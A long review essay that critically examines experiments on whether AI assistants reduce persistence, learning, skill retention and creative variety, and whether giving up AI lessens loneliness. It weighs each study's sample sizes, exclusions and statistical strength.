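Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments. The first gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. It went like this:

1. Chance decided who would have AI (191 people) and who would work alone (163 people).
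2. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough.
3. The AI disappeared without warning.
4. Both groups tried the same last three problems alone.

Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and they could skip problems. Their pay was fixed and wrong answers had no penalty, so skipping a problem meant choosing not to try.

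In the second experiment, 667 people worked on similar problems. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the last three problems in each experiment.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
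| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. Many of the weakest people were therefore removed from the group that worked alone but kept in the AI group. If the removed people were included and had all failed the three final problems, both groups would have solved about 55% of those problems.

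The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding people based only on those problems and the attention check. The two groups lost similar shares of people (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). People without AI also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (*d* = 0.20), or about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 2 times in 100.

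The rise in skipped problems in the second experiment, from 7% to 10%, was not statistically significant. So the claim that AI makes people give up sooner depends on the first experiment, which had lopsided groups, and the reading experiment, which had only 168 people in its analysis.

It is also unclear how much of the lower performance was due to lack of effort. In all three experiments, extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap, and the rest came from wrong answers. The people who had used AI may have answered wrongly because they weren't trying, or because they had practised less than the people without AI, who had just worked through a series of similar problems and seen their mistakes corrected.

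Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Participants were tested immediately after the AI was removed, so the experiments also can't show whether the gap lasts even an hour. The team warns that small effects could build up over years of daily use, but this is speculation, as they partly acknowledge.

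The losses were concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers directly, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people who had no AI. This difference alone doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is harmless.

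But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions from the start. Liu and colleagues point out that all the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the beginning, but those problems evidently didn't detect every difference between the groups. The remaining 12% of the AI group said they hadn't used the AI, and most of them never sent it a message. They worked alone, as the group without AI did, but solved 89% of the final problems, compared with that group's 77%. AI use can't explain that difference, so these people were probably better at fractions or more determined.

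### Learning less in the first place

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of using AI to practise new material in high school. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All then took an exam alone.

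The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%. These percentages are relative, so a student who would have scored 60 on the exam after practising without AI might have scored about 50. An earlier version of the trial's paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice.

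The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm on the exam. Fan rightly warns that this suggests but doesn't prove that a better design prevents the harm. Despite their higher practice scores, students with the tutor did no better on the exam than students who never had AI. Teachers who see only the homework could badly misjudge what these students had learned.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to two groups, which spent two weeks preparing presentations about artificial intelligence. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other was supposed to use only sources such as textbooks, course notes and ordinary web searches. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the other group got 68.5% (*d* = 0.68).

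Part of this gap came from the ChatGPT group studying less. They spent an average of 3.2 hours on the task, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5. The ChatGPT group got 84% of the other group's score in 55% of the time.

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Each student had one topic to present, but the test covered all the topics, according to the paper, so it's unclear how much of the tested material each student had studied. Barcaui also claims that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the study can't show this because nobody took a test at the beginning. The graph of forgetting starts both groups at an assumed 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate.

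Learning can be shallow even when the information is just as good. Dolan describes experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which people received the same facts either as a chatbot's summary or through web search results. Those who read the summary made less effort and later wrote shorter, less factual advice on the topic.

Professionals can also finish a task without learning much from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation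 of coding skills* (2026).

Headlines about this trial and the Turkish one both mention a drop of 17%, but the figures aren't comparable. Developers who used AI scored 17 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 25%. They also finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because developers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them.

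Developers who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, nearly as much as those without AI, while those who let it write everything averaged 39%. But these groups had only seven and four people, who had chosen their own approach, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers in the fractions experiment. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and funded Shen's work through a fellowship, says the analysis doesn't show that the approach caused the difference. It also expects coding agents to harm learning more than the trial's chat assistant did, which is plausible because an agent leaves the programmer even less to do.

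Another problem with such trials is that people who aren't supposed to use AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first test run, 35% of them did, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They then switched to a service that let them check screen recordings. Barcaui didn't check whether the group without ChatGPT really avoided it, so the true gap there could be larger than 11 points. In an online experiment like the one with fractions, cheating could instead make the gap look too big, because someone in the group without AI who had ChatGPT open in another tab from the first problem would still have it for the last three.

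### A decade of mathematics homework

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for similar effects in ordinary study, using ten years of data from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with problems that require students to read and change an interactive graph, which are much harder to give to a chatbot.

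In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. Students didn't get faster at word problems on supervised placement tests. They should have if they had simply become quicker at mathematics, so AI is the most likely reason they did their homework faster.

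The evidence that they learned less is weaker. The team analysed 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests. For word problems, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% of the word problems right, they would now get about 53%. But the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, so the loss might be tiny.

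On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test. This rise and the fall on supervised tests could have different causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain both. For example, pandemic school closures could have left later students worse at reading. Those students would do worse on word problems under supervision, but using AI would hide the decline on unsupervised tests.

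The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the data on study time and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, the study makes it much harder to dismiss the Turkish trial as artificial, because these students cut their study time without any researcher giving them a chatbot.

### What a brain recording can show

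The most famous study of AI and thinking is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues describe its design and criticise it in detail in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026). Three groups of 18 people wrote essays over three sessions, one group using a language model, one a search engine and one no tool. They wore EEG electrodes, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

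Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, or how closely the signals from different electrodes were related. They reported that the people who used the language model had the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. They concluded that long-term use might impair learning, an effect they called "cognitive debt".

Brain connectivity can show that people's brains were working differently while they wrote, but not that anyone had become worse at writing. A difference isn't surprising if one group was composing sentences and the other was reading a chatbot's. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less mental effort, since it could also come from shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

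The fourth session came closest to testing a lasting effect. People who had used the language model wrote without it, and people who had used no tool wrote with the model. Only 18 of the 54 people completed this session, split between the two groups. Connectivity in those who stopped using the AI reportedly didn't return fully to normal, but with so few people this could easily be chance. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants.

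They also found up to 1,000 statistical tests, with no clear account of how the team had corrected for results that arose by chance. In the fourth session, people wrote about topics they had already written about, which alone could change their brain activity. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session. The finding about quoting in the earlier sessions is more believable, but people naturally find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write. Those who used a search engine quoted as accurately as those who used no tool, so outside help didn't always weaken people's memory of their essays.

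### Do people lose skills they already have?

Most of these trials tested people learning something new, so they provide little evidence about the accountant who might lose existing skills. Dolan reports on a review by Trent Cash and three co-authors, who expect learned skills such as algebra to fade without practice. They think basic abilities such as working memory (keeping information in mind for a short time) are much more resilient. In their view, someone who uses AI for all their algebra may forget how to do it but should still be able to relearn it.

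The best evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. This software takes over part of a skilled person's work, though it isn't an AI assistant, since it doesn't converse or write.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before the change and 648 in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of the procedures before the change and 22.4% after.

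Patients were not randomly assigned to AI, so those examined without it after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. If doctors tended to use AI on patients who were more likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in everyone else. Even if the doctors' performance did fall, experienced doctors are unlikely to forget what a growth looks like within three months. They may have become less watchful because they were used to the software pointing things out, which is closer to reduced effort than to a lost skill.

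*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
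|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients and other factors, they were no better or worse once it was gone than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the final change in the odds of finding a growth could plausibly be anywhere from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. In Poland, the odds were 31% lower after adjustment. The two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian result suggests that a decline as large as the Polish one isn't inevitable after using AI. The Norwegian study also had no comparison group, and some of its inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

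Trainees might even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

There seems to be no comparable evidence about AI assistants. A good trial would test experienced programmers without AI, randomly assign half of them to use coding agents for a year, and then retest everyone without AI. It should also give everyone a week of practice and a third test, because a loss of skill matters less if people can recover it that quickly.

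### When people learn more with AI

Some trials found the opposite of the Turkish one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. On tests taken without AI, those who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and they still had this advantage a week later. If scores followed a bell curve, the average student who had used AI would score higher than about 61% of those who hadn't.

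According to Fan's account of this trial, which had 211 participants, the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. Again, the students chose how to use the AI.

Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke also found a benefit in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. They had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial by Pardos and Bhandari (2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, but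 the difference between the two hint groups wasn't significant.

Other trials found no clear effect on learning. Fan describes a trial of 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness* compared trainee chemistry teachers who used AI without guidance to trainees who didn't use it. The AI users designed worse lessons, but critical-thinking scores didn't improve significantly in either group.

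Differences in study time may explain some of the disagreement. Barcaui's students worked on their own schedule, and those with ChatGPT studied for little more than half as many hours as those without it. In a supervised session, a student who gets a quick explanation may have to spend the remaining time on the topic. What students are supposed to learn probably matters too. Reading a good explanation can help someone understand why interest rates affect prices, but becoming fluent in algebra takes practice solving equations, which students miss if an AI solves them.

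Counting the trials on each side would be a poor way to settle the question. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards, and another review that found signs of publication bias, meaning that striking results were more likely to be published. The better trials suggest that AI can make people learn either more or less, and that the most worrying way to use it is to get finished answers to practice problems.

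### The calculator objection

A natural objection to testing people without AI is that the test might measure something that no longer matters. Calculators made people worse at long division, but hardly anyone minds because there is nearly always a calculator nearby. The same might be true of AI assistants if they are just as available.

Rismanchian and colleagues reply that a calculator takes over much less of the thinking than a chatbot does. A student who uses a calculator for a word problem still has to work out what to multiply and whether the result makes sense, while a student who pastes the problem into a chatbot can skip both steps. They also write that calculators caused no decline in retention like the one they found. They cite no study of calculators to support this, though their first point is sound without one.

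Liu and colleagues add that some skills are needed for learning others. A student who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even if they never have to add fractions by hand again. Shen and Tamkin are more concerned about supervision, because a programmer who can't find errors in code can't tell when an AI has made one. That matters a lot because people readily accept wrong answers, though it will matter less as AI makes fewer mistakes or gets better at catching its own.

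The objection is convincing for some skills and not others. An accountant who can no longer write a complicated formula, but can check its output against last year's accounts, has lost little. The loss is important for a 15-year-old who can't follow the next chapter because a chatbot solved every equation in the last one, however good the chatbot is. The doctors are somewhere in between, because if the software fails on the day of an examination, they may miss a growth that can't wait until it is working again.

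## Does reliance on AI make people less creative?

Judges usually rate creative work slightly higher when people make it with an AI assistant, but the work also becomes more like everyone else's. There is much less evidence that people themselves become less creative. In one experiment, students used ChatGPT for creative tasks for five days. When they worked alone a month later, they were no less creative than other students, though their ideas were still more alike.

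These results can easily occur together. Suppose all ten writers at a greeting-card company start using the same assistant. Their verses may get better, half of the verses may now use the same metaphor, and the writers may still be as inventive as before when they work without the assistant.

### How researchers score creativity

One way to measure creativity is to ask judges how novel and useful each piece of work is. Judges who see only a few pieces can't notice that a story's twist also appears in fifty others. They may also mistake a rich vocabulary for rich ideas. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays had more varied words but less varied ideas. Raters still found the later essays more creative, even when considering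 many essays together, apparently because of the wider vocabulary.

Psychologists also use short tests of creativity. The alternate uses test measures divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. People have a few minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and researchers score the number of uses, their originality and how many categories they cover. The remote associates test measures convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that fits. One question might be which word goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (the answer is "book"). These tests are quick and their results are easy to compare, but people who score well may still be unoriginal in longer work, such as writing a novel.

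Researchers measure how alike a set of texts is using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They then calculate how far apart these lists are. This measures variety but not quality, so gibberish could score well. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett tried to make chatbots' answers more varied by increasing their randomness, and got nonsensical sentences.

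Other measures miss similarities that readers would notice. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4's continuations of a story by Kafka. They count as novel by one standard, but readers find them conventional and very similar to each other.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: one worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

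Access to one AI-generated idea raised stories' novelty ratings by 5.4% and their usefulness ratings by 3.7%. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Writers with access to AI didn't rate their own stories any higher than writers without it rated theirs.

Before writing, participants took a quick test of divergent thinking, listing ten words as different from each other as possible. Access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% among writers who did badly on this test, and their stories caught up with the others. It made little difference to writers who did well.

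Access to AI also made the stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. Doshi and Hauser compare this increase with the 8.1-point range of scores among the unassisted stories, and it is about a tenth of that range. But the range is a poor basis for comparison because it depends only on the most and least typical stories. Someone who read six of the stories would probably not notice the difference.

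The writers seem to have stuck fairly closely to GPT-4's suggestions, since their stories were about 5% more similar to its ideas than unassisted stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

In an invented example, four people each write a story about the sea, first alone and then with the same assistant, and a judge scores every story out of 10.

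| Writer | Plot alone | Score | Plot with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A fishermen's strike | 6 | A fishermen's strike | 7 |
| Ben | A shipwreck | 5 | A message in a bottle | 7 |
| Chloe | A lonely mermaid | 4 | A message in a bottle | 6 |
| Dev | A lighthouse keeper | 5 | A message in a bottle | 6 |

Every story improves, and the average score rises from 5 to 6.5, but the stories become less varied. Four writers make six possible pairs, and the plots differ in all six without AI but in only three with it, so variety falls from 100% to 50%. Each writer has good reason to be pleased, but an editor who wants three different stories for an anthology can find only two.

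### Do the results hold up?

Later studies have mostly found the same two effects, but of different sizes. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of 28 studies. People with AI produced work that was slightly more creative than that of people without it (an effect size of 0.27), but their ideas were much less varied (−0.86). The second figure comes from only six experiments.

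*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) analyzed 61 results from 19 studies and found a smaller loss of variety, which *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) puts at 0.33. This estimate is more believable because it uses ten times as many results. If similarity scores followed a bell curve, the average work made with AI would be more like the others than about 63% of works made without it are. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport.

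The gain in quality is less certain. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combines 44 studies and reports a larger effect of 0.54, but also reports possible publication bias. Holzner and colleagues found no clear gain for creative writing (0.05), so the better stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment may not be typical.

The loss of variety also appears outside the laboratory. Moon and colleagues found that essays written after 2022 had more varied words but less varied ideas than earlier ones. The change might have had causes other than ChatGPT, but using AI produced the same pattern in three controlled experiments the team ran.

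The problem persists with newer models. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, had people write short stories and propose scientific hypotheses, either alone or with a Qwen3 model. They then combined the results to simulate groups with different shares of AI users. As that share grew, quality ratings generally rose and variety generally fell. Variety fell fastest in simulated groups whose members copied the model's answers.

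One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested, among other things, that aliens were draining the stars' energy, that a massive cloud was blocking the view, and that the world was an illusion whose artist was erasing the stars. The three AI answers that Nguyen and colleagues print would each seem imaginative if read separately, but all three involve dark matter drifting across the galaxy.

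### When AI adds variety

How much variety falls depends on which parts of the work people leave to the AI. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, hypotheses were more varied than hypotheses people produced alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) reports that stories became more similar in genre only when AI did most of the creative work.

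Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had different contributors in a chain plan, write, review and revise stories. All-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains. When a person did the planning and AI did the rest, the stories were more varied than those from all-AI chains and just as creative. When a person did the revising, variety also rose, but creativity ratings fell.

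Giving everyone the same assistant may be a large part of why AI-assisted stories resemble each other. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and the stories were about as varied as the ones people wrote without AI.

A mixed group of users and non-users can even produce more variety than either would separately. Nguyen and colleagues express this with a formula. If a share *x* of people use AI, then

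variety = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M*

where *H* is the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* is the average difference between two works made with it, and *M* is the average difference between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.9, *A* is 0.8 and *M* is 1, because AI leads people to ideas that nobody has alone. If half of the people use AI, variety rises from 0.9 to 0.925. If everyone does, it falls to 0.8.

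This may help explain the results of *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), which compared networks of people, networks of AI and mixed networks over many rounds of storytelling. The AI networks' stories started the most varied but became more alike, while the mixed networks' stories ended up the most varied.

AI can also widen the range of ideas that one person considers. In the month-long experiment with students, those with ChatGPT thought of uses in 9.8 categories on the fourth day, compared with 6.1 for those without it. The ChatGPT users' answers overlapped more with other people's, but that overlap makes no difference to someone who wants more ideas for a child's birthday party.

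People with less practice seem to gain the most from AI. Holzner and colleagues found a fairly large benefit for laypeople (0.65) but no clear benefit for people from universities or business. Their conclusion that experts don't benefit is too strong, because many of the university participants were students. Still, the results fit Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI mainly helped the less creative writers.

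Averages can also make the loss of variety look worse than it is. Suppose two more people, who would never have written a story without AI, each add another story about a message in a bottle to the four unassisted stories about the sea. The average difference between stories falls, but readers can still choose any of the original four. Variety is lost only when someone like Chloe gives up her story about a mermaid.

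### Are people less creative once the AI is gone?

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total to test whether using AI makes people less creative. In the first, 460 people did the alternate uses test with three objects. They were randomly assigned to work alone, see seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, or see seven strategies for coming up with their own ideas. After playing Snake for a minute, everyone did the test alone with a new object.

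People who had seen strategies were then less original than those who had never had AI, and their ideas were less varied. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no significant loss of originality or variety. They may not have relied on the AI much. People typically submitted fewer ideas than they were shown, even though GPT-4o's ideas scored almost half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale than those the participants submitted.

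The second experiment gave 640 people remote associates puzzles. For the first three, some worked alone, some saw GPT-4o's answer, and some saw related words meant to guide them. Everyone then tried two more puzzles without AI. Those who had received guidance solved about 11 percentage points fewer than those who had always worked alone. Those who had seen answers did not do significantly worse.

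This is almost the reverse of the experiments with fractions, in which people who had asked for answers did worst afterwards. One possible reason is that solving three word puzzles teaches people very little, so those who saw the answers missed little useful practice. The guidance was also long, and people had only a minute for each puzzle, so they may have been tired by the end. Kumar and colleagues conclude that AI may hinder independent creativity, but their results support this only for the coaching they tested, and only for a few minutes afterwards.

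Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran the month-long experiment, which had 61 students:

1. On day 1, everyone did two creative tasks alone.
2. From day 2 to day 6, about half of the students, chosen at random, used ChatGPT for such tasks and the rest worked alone.
3. On day 7, everyone worked alone again.
4. On day 30, everyone listed uses for a sponge without AI.

Students did much better while they had ChatGPT, but their advantage mostly disappeared when they lost it. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but their data don't show this, because the ChatGPT group fell back to about the same level as the other group, not below it. The two groups' novelty scores on day 30 are nearly equal in one table, but the ChatGPT group is significantly ahead in another.

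The more worrying result is that the ChatGPT group's ideas stayed more alike. The two groups had started out almost equal, but on day 30 the average similarity was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other. Perhaps the students who had used ChatGPT remembered some of the same suggestions. That would make their ideas more predictable without making any student less able to think of new ones. One test with a sponge is also not enough to show that the effect is real.

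De Rooij and Biskjaer found some further evidence that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, but it comes from only a few studies. According to Dolan, they stress that their findings don't show that AI reduces creativity.

### Heavy and compulsive use

A month is short compared with years of daily use. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites predictions that creativity will waste away as people keep reusing AI's output, but these come from theoretical models. The review also links long hours of passive screen use to a less flexible imagination, but this is weak evidence about people who use AI to write. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) treat long-term loss of creativity as an idea that researchers still need to test.

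AI may also make creative work less enjoyable. In an experiment with 225 university students, Mei, Brewis and colleagues found that AI improved the students' creative writing but worsened their experience of it (*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*). Over several years, this could matter more than a small change in test scores, because people who enjoy writing less will probably do less of it.

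None of these experiments measured whether people could control their use of AI, so they can't show what compulsive use does to creativity. The effect may depend on what people do with the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for every idea may get little practice coming up with their own. But a person who stays up until 4 a.m. writing scenes with AI characters may be writing more fiction than ever, even if they are failing at school.

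## Are people better off when they use AI less?

People who give up AI assistants for two weeks probably become slightly less lonely, but there is no sign that their mood improves. The best evidence comes from one trial of people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. No trial has tested whether people who can't control their use are better off using AI less.

A usage limit can reduce AI use without helping the user. If a student's companion app locks at midnight and the student switches to TikTok, they get no more sleep. A programmer whose coding agent stops halfway through a useful task at 3 p.m. may end up worse off.

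### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, ran their deactivation experiment between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who spent at least 15 minutes a day with it and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The team randomly assigned 306 participants to go without assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. The one-day group served as the comparison. Its members also gave up AI so that the two groups would be about equally likely to drop out, and less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

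A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the study relied on participants to admit it. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

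| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

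The effect on loneliness is small. If the groups started out equal and scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would end up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological well-being. The paper's abstract describes a significant increase in time spent socialising, but the only significant result for socialising was that the gap between the groups widened from day to day.

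Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that giving it up could still make people less lonely, because AI replaces small requests for help from other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may phone their mother instead and end up talking for half an hour.

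Participants' comments give this idea some support. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% reported little or no change, about as many as reported an improvement.

### How far to trust the result

The trial left out anyone who refused to give up AI for $40 a week, probably including some people whose jobs depend on AI and some who felt unable to stop. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to feel better without it. Having the comparison group abstain for one day can reduce that problem but not remove it.

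Fourteen percent of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly having a busy, sociable month, those who stayed would be lonelier on average, making the benefit of giving up AI look too large. The benefit would look too small if the people who left were mostly unhappy.

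The team recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30, but the reduction in loneliness they found was 0.10. A simple comparison of two groups of 250 would detect a true effect of that size only about one time in five. Repeated surveys improve those odds, but when a study can barely detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. Judging from the reported *p*-value, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19.

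The team had also registered a plan to compare the first survey with the last, but their main analysis used all five surveys. That is a sensible way to use the data, and a version of the planned analysis that adjusted for dropout gave estimates of similar size and direction. Still, chance alone would produce a gap in loneliness this large about 3 times in 100, which is close enough to the usual threshold of 5 in 100 that the choice of model could matter. Loneliness was also one of two main predictions, along with mood, and a strict correction for testing both would make the loneliness result narrowly miss that threshold.

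In a follow-up survey two weeks later, the two-week group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is somewhat reassuring but also puzzling, because if using AI makes people lonelier, the gap should shrink once they go back to it. Perhaps the two-week group kept up new habits, such as having lunch with a colleague. They also reported using AI much less than the one-day group did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use wasn't significant.

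The effect is probably real but may well be smaller than 0.10. The evidence for it would be more convincing if people became lonelier in trials that increased their AI use.

### Trials that assign more AI

In the largest such trial, personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The group assigned these conversations also became less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet the AI group rated their AI conversations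 as more pleasant, on average, than the comparison group rated theirs. If that is typical, people can't judge whether these conversations are good for them by how much they enjoy them.

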